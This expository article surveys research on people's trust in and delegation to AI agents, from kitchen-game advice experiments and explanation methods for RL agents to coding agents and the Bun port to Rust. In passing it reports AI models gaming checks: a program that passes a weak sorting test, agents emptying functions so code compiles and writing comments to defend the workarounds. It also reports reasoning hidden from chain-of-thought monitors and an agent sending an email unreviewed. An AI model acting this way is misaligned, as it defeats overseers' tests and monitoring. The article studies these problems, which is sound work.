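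The learned tip surprised players because they had just found out that the server was a bad cook. One player noted that the server needed 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef needed 8. If the sous-chef cooks three burgers and the server cooks one, the sous-chef spends 24 steps cooking and the server spends 12. If they cook two each, the sous-chef spends 16 steps and the server spends 24. Total cooking rises from 36 steps to 40, but the sous-chef has eight more steps for other jobs. A player who compares only how many steps each needs for a single burger will think the tip is wrong.

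The high figure for the earlier players' tip overstates its effect. Players without any tip had the server cook once about as often as players who saw that tip, so most of those who "followed" it would have done the same anyway. A company that judged a system's advice by how often staff act in line with it would overrate this tip.

Use of the learned tip more than doubled over the four rounds. Lee and Sinchaisri read comments from 247 players who had received it. Some treated it as a rule they had to follow, while others took it as a hint to use the server more, tried it as an experiment, or ignored it at first. One player ignored it for two rounds, needing 38 steps each time, then followed it and finished the next two rounds in 34 steps, the minimum. Another had the server cook twice in the first round after the chef left, needed 41 steps, then abandoned the tip and took 38 steps in every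 later round.

The second player's reaction resembles algorithm aversion, but someone with no special dislike of algorithms could react the same way. This player had only one bad round as evidence. Following the tip was not enough to produce a good result, because the player still had to fit the rest of the strategy around it. Lee and Sinchaisri also point out that players can finish in 35 steps with the server cooking once. The learned tip therefore saves at best one step over a strategy that may be easier to find, although in the experiment it produced better results on average than the earlier players' tip.

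A few players had trouble understanding the tip. One wondered whether chopping counted as cooking, and another could not keep track of what the server had cooked. But most comments about obstacles concerned advice that seemed wrong, was hard to put into practice, or had led to a bad round.

In a follow-up with 60 new players, Lee and Sinchaisri asked players before each round whether they intended to follow the tip. From the second round without the chef, players who reported any of these three obstacles were less likely to intend to follow it. Bad outcomes had the strongest correlation with this intention, at −0.46. Players described the obstacles for the whole game, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

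Players' intentions also predicted their behaviour poorly. In the first two rounds without the chef, intending to follow the tip did not correlate significantly with following it. In the last two, the correlation was about 0.3, so intention accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in behaviour. A manager who saw only the players' actions would therefore mistake some of their difficulty in following the tip for distrust of it.

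### Letting people change the answer

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to get people to use an algorithm they know is imperfect. In three studies, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that experts had built. Participants were willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

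Limiting how far people can change a model's forecasts also limits how much error they can add. In the first business-school experiment, the model's forecasts in the betting stage missed by an average of 22.1 points and people's by 26.6. If people could move each of the model's forecasts by at most 3 points, the average error could not exceed 25.1, even if every change were in the wrong direction. An employer could therefore let staff make small changes and still get better forecasts than the staff would make alone.

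The guarantee holds because one forecast does not affect the next. When decisions are linked, a small change to one can undo the benefit of the others. In the kitchen, having the server cook once instead of twice makes a perfect round impossible. Doctors who followed only part of the AI Clinician's advice ran a similar risk. These forecasting studies are therefore weak evidence that small adjustments to an RL policy would be harmless.

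People who adjust every forecast have to look at each one, so this kind of control can lead people to use a system more without letting it run longer between checks. The forecasting studies do not show whether limits set in advance and an off switch, like those Google's cooling operators had, would reassure people as much.

Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* describes a field experiment at a company that runs drinks vending machines, where an algorithm advised workers on which products to stock. On average, workers were reluctant to follow the advice, but they became more willing once it included their own sales forecasts. They may have liked having some influence. The new advice may also have been closer to what they would have done, or their forecasts may have improved it.

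*An intelligent fashion replenishment system based on data analytics and experts judgement* (2019) reports good results in high-end fashion shops whose managers could change an algorithm's stock proposals, but it does not test the effect of those changes separately.

Designers can also change the advice so that workers are more likely to accept it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where a system recommends a box size for each order. Researchers modified the recommendations that workers were more likely than not to overrule. Refusals fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

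Such changes can help because worse advice can save more time overall if more workers follow it. If 30% of workers follow advice that saves ten minutes, the average saving is three minutes. If 80% follow advice that saves five minutes, the average is four. The comparison reverses if workers get used to the first piece of advice and 60% eventually follow it, because it then saves an average of six minutes. The designers also have to subtract the time workers would have saved without advice. In the kitchen, workers would have done most of what the popular tip recommended anyway.

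### What would separate the causes

The kitchen experiments are good evidence that people refuse advice that surprises them, since players could read the tips and did not know their source. The most surprising tip was also hard to apply, so surprise probably explains only part of the refusals. The forecasting studies support lack of control as a separate cause, because people accepted the advice once they could change it even slightly. The evidence for social proof is weaker, because it comes from interviews at one company, where the model that colleagues supported was also the opaque one.

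Opacity has the least support as a cause of refusal. It may still matter where a bad decision can kill someone or where an employee has to justify decisions to an inspector, but these tasks involved neither. To test opacity and social proof separately, a company could give all its allocators the same forecasts, show only half of them the formula, and tell half of each group that colleagues had tested the formula.

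Colleagues' approval and small adjustments could also lead people to accept a bad algorithm. The kitchen players had a better way to judge their tip, because they could follow it in one round, ignore it in the next, and compare the results. An allocator who sends ten handbags to a shop instead of six never finds out how the same week would have gone with six.

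## Experiments that explain an agent's behaviour to people

Explaining a system to its operators is a common proposal for helping them judge it when they cannot easily test it. Explanations did not raise air traffic controllers' agreement with advice overall, and stock allocators overruled a formula they understood more often than a model they did not understand. But neither group was judging a deep RL policy that chose every action itself. Other researchers have built explanations for such policies and tested the explanations on people, mostly in video games.

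Experiments that explain an agent's behaviour to people measure three outcomes: whether people can predict what the agent will do, whether they trust it more, and whether they rely on it when they should and not otherwise. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. For example, an explanation that reveals that an agent plays badly should help people predict its actions but lower their trust in it.

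### One decision in a small game

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) used a game small enough to show what each kind of explanation computes. An agent moves across a grid and earns 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It loses 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping on lava and 0.1 for every step. The game ends when the agent reaches a goal tile, or after 70 steps.

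Suppose two routes lead to the goal:

| Route | Balls | Lava | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, across one lava tile | 4 + 2 = 6 | −3 | 10 × −0.1 = −1 | 2 |
| Right | 2 | 0 | 6 × −0.1 = −0.6 | 1.4 |

An observer sees the agent go left and walk into lava. If we ignore the discount, a well-trained network would correctly estimate the total reward for each of the two actions, but an ordinary network outputs only those totals, not the separate rewards that add up to them.

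### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the inputs that most affect a network's output. One way to compute it is to alter one part of the input at a time and measure how far the output moves:

saliency of part i = |Q(s, a) − Q(sᵢ, a)|,

where s is the real situation, sᵢ is the same situation with part i altered, and Q is the estimated value of action a. Removing the left route's blue ball lowers the value of going left from 2 to −2, so the ball's saliency is 4. Removing the lava raises the value to 5, which gives the lava a saliency of 3. The green ball on that route gets 2.

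The resulting map shows that the lava matters, but not whether it counts for or against going left. It also leaves out the penalty for the steps and the comparison with the other route. Many methods alter pixels instead of whole objects, for instance by blurring a small patch. This produces pictures that never occur in the game, so the network's output for them may mean little.

Researchers have often read more into saliency maps than the maps can support. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about RL agents. Those 11 papers made 46 such claims. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment.

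In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents open a tunnel through the bricks and seem to aim the ball at it, and a saliency map can highlight the area around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the map should have highlighted the tunnel just as strongly in its new place. Instead, the highlighting faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when it moved right.

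They also tested an agent in Amidar, the game in which an earlier experiment had shown that spectators were imagining tactics. The score display was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. When the researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, the agent's results worsened by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed. An operator who watched only the map would not have noticed that the agent was doing worse.

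### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition recovers the columns of the table. The designers split the reward into types before training, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each type c. The estimates add up to the usual value:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

A display then shows each estimate as a bar. In the grid game, the bars for going left would be +6 for balls, −3 for lava and −1 for steps, so a viewer can see that the balls outweigh the lava. The bars do not show which inputs led to these estimates, or whether the estimates are right. The method also needs a reward that splits into meaningful parts. It would reveal little about AlphaGo, whose reward depended only on winning, or about the AI Clinician, whose reward depended only on whether the patient survived.

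*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people with no background in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four quadrants at each of 14 decision points. Its reward had six parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw it with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

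People who had seen both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who had seen neither. When the researchers compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, they found a significant effect (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

Predictions did not improve in the same way. The group that predicted best varied from one decision to the next, and no group got better with practice. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with none predicted best. Some participants complained that they had too much to take in. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

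The explanations also failed to prepare people for counter-intuitive choices, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. No group predicted these choices better than the 25% expected from guessing. Participants made each prediction before they saw the explanation for that choice, so the bars may still have justified it afterwards. But an operator needs to know roughly what the agent will do before delegating decisions to it.

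### Strategy summaries

A strategy summary shows people clips of the agent in selected situations. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, used a method called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which rates each situation by how much depends on the agent's choice:

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a).

At the fork in the grid game, this is 2 − 1.4 = 0.6. In an empty corridor, where the next best action might waste a single step, it is only 0.1. The method picks the situations with the highest ratings and skips any that closely resemble one it has already picked. A viewer would therefore see the agent cross the lava but not learn why.

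A summary can also miss the agent's worst weaknesses, because the ratings come from the agent's own estimates. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stayed close to 100% until just before it lost its ring of stones. According to those estimates, its earlier moves made little difference, so the method would probably have left out the moves that lost the game.

Huber and colleagues trained three Pacman agents with different rewards and recruited 133 people online. Participants saw five clips of each agent, with or without saliency maps. They named the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, and for each pair of agents they chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct answer.

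| Clips | Saliency maps | Better agent chosen | Score for naming important objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.5 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| Selected by the method | No | 70% | 2.5 |
| Selected by the method | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw random clips without saliency maps picked the better agent only about half the time, as they would have by guessing. The choice of clips made a clear difference, but its effect on picking the better agent was significant only without the maps. Adding the maps had no significant effect on either measure. In a pilot study, some people thought an agent was good when the highlighting was spread widely, because it seemed to consider more information, but the agent had not yet learned what was important.

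Huber and colleagues treat the choice between agents as a measure of appropriate trust. This choice is better evidence of correct reliance than a questionnaire, because participants' pay depended on it. But participants could not choose to play the game themselves, so the experiment does not show whether they would have delegated to any of the agents.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

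A decision tree can replace the network that controls an agent, whereas saliency maps, reward bars and clips all leave the network in control. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a situation, such as whether there is lava ahead and whether a blue ball lies behind it, and each branch ends in an action.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe VIPER, an algorithm that copies a trained network into a tree:

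1. Let the network play several games and record the situations that come up.
2. Label each situation with the action the network would choose.
3. Draw a training sample from these situations, giving each one the weight w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), the value of following the network minus the value of the worst action.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
5. Let the tree play new games, label the new situations with the network's choices, and add them to the old ones.
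6. Repeat from step 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the tree that performs best in tests.

The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to situations the network would never reach, and it needs examples of them to learn how to recover. The weights make the tree most accurate where mistakes lose the most points. At the fork, the wrong route loses 0.6 points. Next to a lava tile with nothing behind it, a wrong step loses about 3, so that situation gets about five times the weight.

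| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The tree matched the network on three tasks and lost about 4% on the running robot. Its size is a bigger problem, since nobody could read all 9,757 nodes. Some of them may be unnecessary, because *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out a more basic limit, which is that a copied tree performs poorly if trees cannot approximate the network well.

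The Pong trees also take in numbers such as the ball's position and speed rather than the raw picture, so someone has to supply inputs that people understand. A tree also shows when the agent takes an action but not why. An operator could learn from the tree that the agent crosses lava if there is a blue ball behind it, but not that the reward for the ball is larger than the penalty for the lava.

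A tree's main advantage is that a computer can check it quickly. The tree for simplified Pong had played perfectly in tests, but a verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from this position, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault. The researchers added one node to the tree and proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired version never loses. The proof does not cover the original network, which may have other faults, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to run the tree.

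### Explanations that help developers find faults

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps as a source of ideas, which researchers can then test by changing the game. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations help programmers find and fix bugs. It recommends detailed explanations, such as decision rules, for the experts who build an agent, and fast, simple ones for its users.

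In Anderson's experiment, an explanation revealed a bug. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent expected heavy losses from damage to its own side even when it was attacking enemies. The researchers traced the error to the training method, in which the agent made some moves at random and included their consequences in its estimates. In the grid game, an agent trained this way would undervalue any path beside lava because it had sometimes stepped into the lava during training, even if it never did so afterwards.

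Only eight of 124 people found this fault, so an explanation on an operator's screen would be an unreliable safeguard. But a development team needs only one person to notice a fault, and can then rerun the game to check. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes saliency maps more useful for this work by systematically measuring how an agent's attention develops, so researchers rely less on their impressions of individual maps.

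### Better predictions without more trust

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, measured prediction and trust in the same experiment. They drew a graph of how actions and quantities in the strategy game StarCraft II affect one another, and an algorithm learned the strength of each effect while the agent trained. To explain an action, their system follows the graph from the action to the goal. If a user asks why the agent built supply depots instead of barracks, the explanation is that it needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

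The researchers divided 120 people into four groups of 30, who watched five clips with or without explanations and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one. The group with causal explanations averaged 10.9 points out of 16, and the group that saw only the video averaged 8.5. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. When the researchers counted only correct answers, the averages were about 5.5 out of eight with causal explanations and 4.2 without.

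The groups' trust in the agent did not differ significantly on ratings of confidence, predictability, reliability or safety. With 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with an agent, or that this one was not a trustworthy player. If the agent was untrustworthy, an explanation that raised trust in it would have done harm.

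Later studies have mostly confirmed that explanations can improve understanding. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants answered significantly more prediction questions correctly with a new kind of explanation for teams of agents than with an older one, and they rated the new one higher. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) removed the need to draw a causal graph by hand, though experts still had to choose the quantities in it. In an exploratory study, experts found the graphs useful for inspecting an agent's overall strategy.

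In *Why?* (2022), Mishra, Soni and colleagues fitted a decision tree to an agent's policy and used it to answer questions about why the agent took an action, why it did not take another, and when it would take a given action. They tested it on a taxi game, a box-stacking robot and a system that recommends HIV drugs. Charts based on the tree promoted trust and understanding better than a written explanation did. This comparison does not show how much people would have trusted the agents without any explanation.

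### Whether people delegate more, and rightly

Solomon and colleagues came closest to answering this question. In their experiment, 280 online participants corrected the grid agent's moves over five rounds. After each round, the system proposed a policy that agreed better with the corrections but could be worse overall. A control group got every update automatically. Everyone else saw the old and new policies side by side and could reject the update. One group saw them on the board it had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

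When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the board with the greatest contrast judged the update correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar board. But those who saw the familiar board rated the demonstration higher for showing the effect of their feedback. A designer who relied on these ratings might have chosen the less useful demonstration.

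Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play a final round that determined their bonus. People in the contrast group delegated most often. Their rate was significantly higher than in the group shown random boards (p = 0.02), but not than in the groups shown the familiar board (p = 0.068) or no demonstration (p = 0.078). The researchers used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. The contrast group was the only one in which people who delegated had significantly better agents than people who didn't.

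This is some evidence that a well-chosen demonstration helps people delegate to the right agents. It is weaker evidence that demonstrations make people more willing to delegate, because the contrast group also ended up with better agents than the control group and the group with random boards. Solomon and colleagues also did not measure whether each agent would have outscored its participant. On average, participants rated the agents as worse players than themselves, so many of those who kept control may have been right to do so.

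*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found more correct reliance in a different task, where experts answered questions with an AI system's help. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7%. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%. But these experts had already seen the answer and could check the evidence against the question, so they were accepting advice rather than delegating.

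*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites research in which explanations led people to follow an AI's recommendations more often, including wrong ones, without improving the accuracy of the person and AI together. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified cases with help from simple models that did not use RL. Seeing similar past cases improved people's overall performance, but seeing which inputs had mattered did not. On one of the two tasks, people who were shown which inputs had mattered scored lower on average than the control group.

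For some decisions, test results may be more useful than an explanation. Solomon's system needed both policies' scores on every candidate board to find the one with the greatest contrast, so it could simply have shown participants the average scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly calls for research into whether users' trust matches an agent's performance more closely when they are given reliability estimates from repeated tests instead of the agent's own statements of confidence.

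## Software agents and machine-checked proofs

The agents in the explanation experiments mostly played games, but software agents edit files, run programs and send email, so delegating to one can have real consequences. Such an agent is built around a language model, a neural network that produces text. Nobody can read the model's reasons from its parameters, but it can write out its reasoning in ordinary language, and a computer can test much of what it produces. People may therefore be able to judge an agent's results even if they cannot judge how it works.

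### From predicting text to completing tasks

Developers train a language model in two main stages. It first learns to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

L = −Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually comes next. A probability of 90% for the right token adds only 0.11 to this sum, while a probability of 1% adds 4.6. At this stage the model learns what text is likely, whether or not it is true or useful, so it may continue faulty code with more faulty code.

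The second stage is RL. The model's probabilities are already a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Developers give the model tasks, such as repairing a program, and let it run commands and read the results. They reward the attempts that succeed, and training makes the choices in those attempts more likely. The reward can favour behaviour the developers did not want. If the only test of a sorting program uses the input 3, 1, 2, a program that always prints 1, 2, 3 earns the full reward.

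Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. An operator can read this text, whereas KataGo and BCOOLER produced no explanations. But the reward usually depends on the result, so training does not require the text to describe how the model reached it. A model can also do part of its reasoning inside the network without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can also reason better without writing, and that RL can increase their control over what their written reasoning contains. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An operator may catch an agent's mistake by reading its reasoning, but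 reasoning that looks harmless is weak evidence that the agent made no mistake.

### What users let a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's language model, Claude. Some of the data comes from Claude Code, an agent for programmers. By default, users must approve each of its actions, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

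Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Experienced users apparently stopped approving each action and watched for problems instead, much as ENEOS's operators stopped typing in valve settings but could still switch the algorithm off. Some of the difference may also come from people who disliked the agent and gave it up early. Convenience probably matters too, because approving every action would take a lot of time for the average user, who spends 20 hours a week with Claude Code according to a later Anthropic report.

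The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

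If such an overhang exists, it is a trust gap, but these figures are weak evidence of its size. Anthropic compares the short turns with METR's estimate that the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It warns that the two measures are not directly comparable, because METR measured how long the tasks would take a person and nothing was at stake in its tests. A 50% success rate is also too low for most work. Under Ord's rule, which assumes a constant risk of failure, the same model would complete 43-minute tasks 90% of the time and four-minute tasks 99% of the time. A user who needs 99% reliability therefore has good reason to check often. Many turns are also probably short because the user asked for something small.

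Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks. The lower share for complex tasks is some evidence against the claim that a lack of trust keeps processes small, because people who only delegated processes small enough to check should have supervised complex tasks at least as much as simple ones. However, Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether customers reviewed the results later in their own systems.

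Agents can reduce the need for supervision by stopping when they are unsure. The organisers of the power-grid competition wanted their agents to be able to do this. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

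### Companies that kept a human reviewer

Letting an agent change a production system, the version of the software that customers use, is riskier than letting it change a programmer's private copy, where mistakes are easy to undo. The technology news site VentureBeat asked companies whether they would allow agents to make production changes on the basis of automated tests alone. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said they already allowed this for certain changes or planned to within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In August, 56% said so, and the share who expected to keep human approval had risen from 20% to 42%.

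The August survey had 140 respondents. Excluding the 16% whose organisations did not use autonomous agents leaves about 118, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The samples were not random, because VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members each month. People with the final say on buying AI made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. Their larger share does not explain the drop, because the figure also fell among these buyers, from 88% to 61%.

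But the groups may have differed in other ways. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which seems too fast to reflect a real change in how companies work, so the surveys are weak evidence that companies in general became more cautious. They also combine current practice with plans. In August, only 32% of respondents at companies with agents said their companies already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

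Respondents had some reason for caution. Of those whose organisations test AI features before release, 61% said that at least one feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. This could happen even if the tests are usually right. A company that releases 20 features a year, each with a 5% chance of such a failure, has a 64% chance of at least one. But a company in that position might reasonably refuse to rely on the tests alone.

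Large companies that sell physical goods appear to delegate even less. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a survey of 60 senior technology executives at American firms with revenue of at least $1 billion. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking up information. None fully allowed agents to act on their own. The firms were not avoiding AI, since they used it for 31 to 35 of 75 business tasks. But the sample is small. If it was split evenly between the three industries, the 5% of retailers that let agents act with human approval would be a single company.

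### Students who wanted to see the email first

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied which of an agent's actions people want to approve. They asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

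| Task | Trust | Wish to approve | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.80 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.70 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 | 4.70 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 4.30 |
| Find the right file to submit for a grade | 3.80 | 2.40 | 4.80 |

The researchers considered the last task the highest-stakes one, but students most wanted the agent to ask for approval before sending the email. In the last task, the agent only named the file to submit, so a student could check it first. It sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students mentioned this as a problem. One of them had explicitly told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have paused for review.

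Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where people accept that an agent did a job well but wish it had asked first. They suggest that the students objected to the agent sending an email because the action was irreversible and visible to someone else. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate these two causes. The email also received the lowest rating for success, so its quality may explain part of the low trust. The messages were sent from a test account, and students writing to a real professor might care even more.

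An agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would rarely interrupt its user, since about 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's data appeared irreversible. The user would still see every email before it went out, but would have to read the drafts carefully. Pochampally and colleagues cite an experiment by Virk and Liu in which people without programming experience often missed critical flaws in AI-generated analyses of code, even after a warning that the AI makes mistakes.

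### Executives who trust AI over themselves

In August 2026, the research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the executives and 34.8% of the managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of workers who manage nobody. The sample included 503 executives, so the gap between them and workers who manage nobody is hard to attribute to chance.

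Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, thinks AI is good at summaries for executives and less good at the specific problems other workers face. If he is right, the executives who decide how much to delegate may mainly see AI do tasks where its mistakes are hard to notice. Their employees could judge it better.

The survey measured stated trust, and Peck points out that it does not show whether executives follow AI's advice when a decision matters. In the sepsis experiments, doctors rated AI poorly but still changed their prescriptions, so people may rely on AI more or less than they say. Trusting AI over oneself is also sometimes justified, because AI is better at some tasks. Still, the survey makes it harder to argue that people in charge generally trust AI too little.

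### How tests replaced reading in the Bun port

In May 2026, a large software project relied on automated checks for work that no person could have read in full. Bun, a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, is downloaded over 22 million times a month. Its code consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, and memory management errors kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such errors before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes how Claude translated the program into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

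Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, though even that may be optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one has to copy.

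At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner read many of them and relied on other checks for the rest:

| Check | What it could catch | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's compiler | Code that breaks the language's rules, including many memory errors | Agents emptied some functions to make them compile |
| Two reviewing agents for each piece of code | Plausible code with a hidden fault | The reviewers were also copies of Claude and may have shared its blind spots |
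| Bun's test suite | Differences from the old program's behaviour | At least 19 faults got through |
| Sumner's own reading | Agents working in the wrong way | No one could read a million new lines in 11 days |

The reviewing agents saw only the new code, without the reasoning of the agent that had written it, and had instructions to find reasons the code was wrong. They caught, for instance, code that would have freed the same memory twice.

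The test suite was the most important check. It was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Zig and Rust versions in exactly the same way. On one platform it contained 60,624 tests and nearly 1.4 million assertions about what the program should do. An agent can pass tests by weakening them, as in the example of the sorting program, so how far tests can be trusted depends on who controls them. Nobody skipped or deleted a test during the port, and Sumner checked by hand that the tests were running.

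The functions the agents emptied show why this control was necessary. Sumner had asked for code that compiles, and an empty function compiles. The agents also began adding long comments to justify such workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, rather than correcting the functions one by one. The problem stopped within a few hours.

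Sumner supervised the 11-day port, spending most of that time reading outputs and adjusting the agents' instructions. After trying the process on three files, Sumner started it on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, agents were disrupting each other's work and needed new rules. But no person approved each of the 6,778 sets of changes. Agents also repaired errors, including about 16,000 that the compiler found, so the formula for a run without errors does not apply.

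Sumner considered passing all the tests enough to adopt the new code as the main version, but not enough to release it. The team added fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails, and 11 rounds of automated security review. Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in an installed copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already using it in its own product.

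Most of the 19 known faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the old program did necessary work inside an internal check. Rust removes such checks from the version users receive, so that version skipped the work, while the developers' version still functioned. In another, an agent left in a temporary number that reduced the limit on stored long filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded it. The tests had apparently never covered a project that large.

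The nineteen faults that people had found by July amount to one for every 28,000 lines of the old program, but there may be others. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Sumner could accept some undiscovered faults because the team can correct them in the next release, whereas a later correction cannot undo the failure of a collision-avoidance system in the air.

### How a proof checker works

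A test suite checks the cases someone thought of, while a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. But proofs are hard to check. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map relied on computer calculations. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Georges Gonthier later wrote the whole proof in about 60,000 lines for a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step.

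Lean is a widely used proof assistant. A user writes a statement in an unambiguous formal language. A person or an AI system then writes a proof, which Lean translates into elementary steps. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from a fixed set of rules. For example, one rule lets a proof conclude B from a proof of A and a proof that A implies B. If an agent proves something slightly different from A, the kernel rejects the step.

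The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or how. An agent may be opaque and make many absurd failed attempts, but the proof that finally passes is still valid. People therefore need to trust only the kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine. They can also run the proof through a second, independently written checker in case the kernel has a bug.

Until recently, writing machine-checked proofs took too much work for most purposes. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* calls tools like Lean the most trustworthy kind of formal method but notes that even experts find them slow to use. When it was written, Claude Code could complete many difficult steps but still needed a person to manage the project.

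### A 15,000-page proof in 24 days

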